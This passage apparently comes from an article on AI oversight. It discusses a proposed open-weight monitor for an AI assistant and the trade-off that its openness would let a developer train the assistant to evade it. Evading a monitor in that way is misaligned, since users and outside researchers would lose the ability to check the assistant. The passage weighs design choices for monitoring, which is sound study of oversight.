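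Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a separate monitor with open weights, which anyone could download and run. A user could run it without depending on the assistant's developer, and outside researchers could examine it. But the developer could also download it and train the assistant to evade it. Keeping the monitor secret would make this harder, but users would then have to trust whoever controls it.
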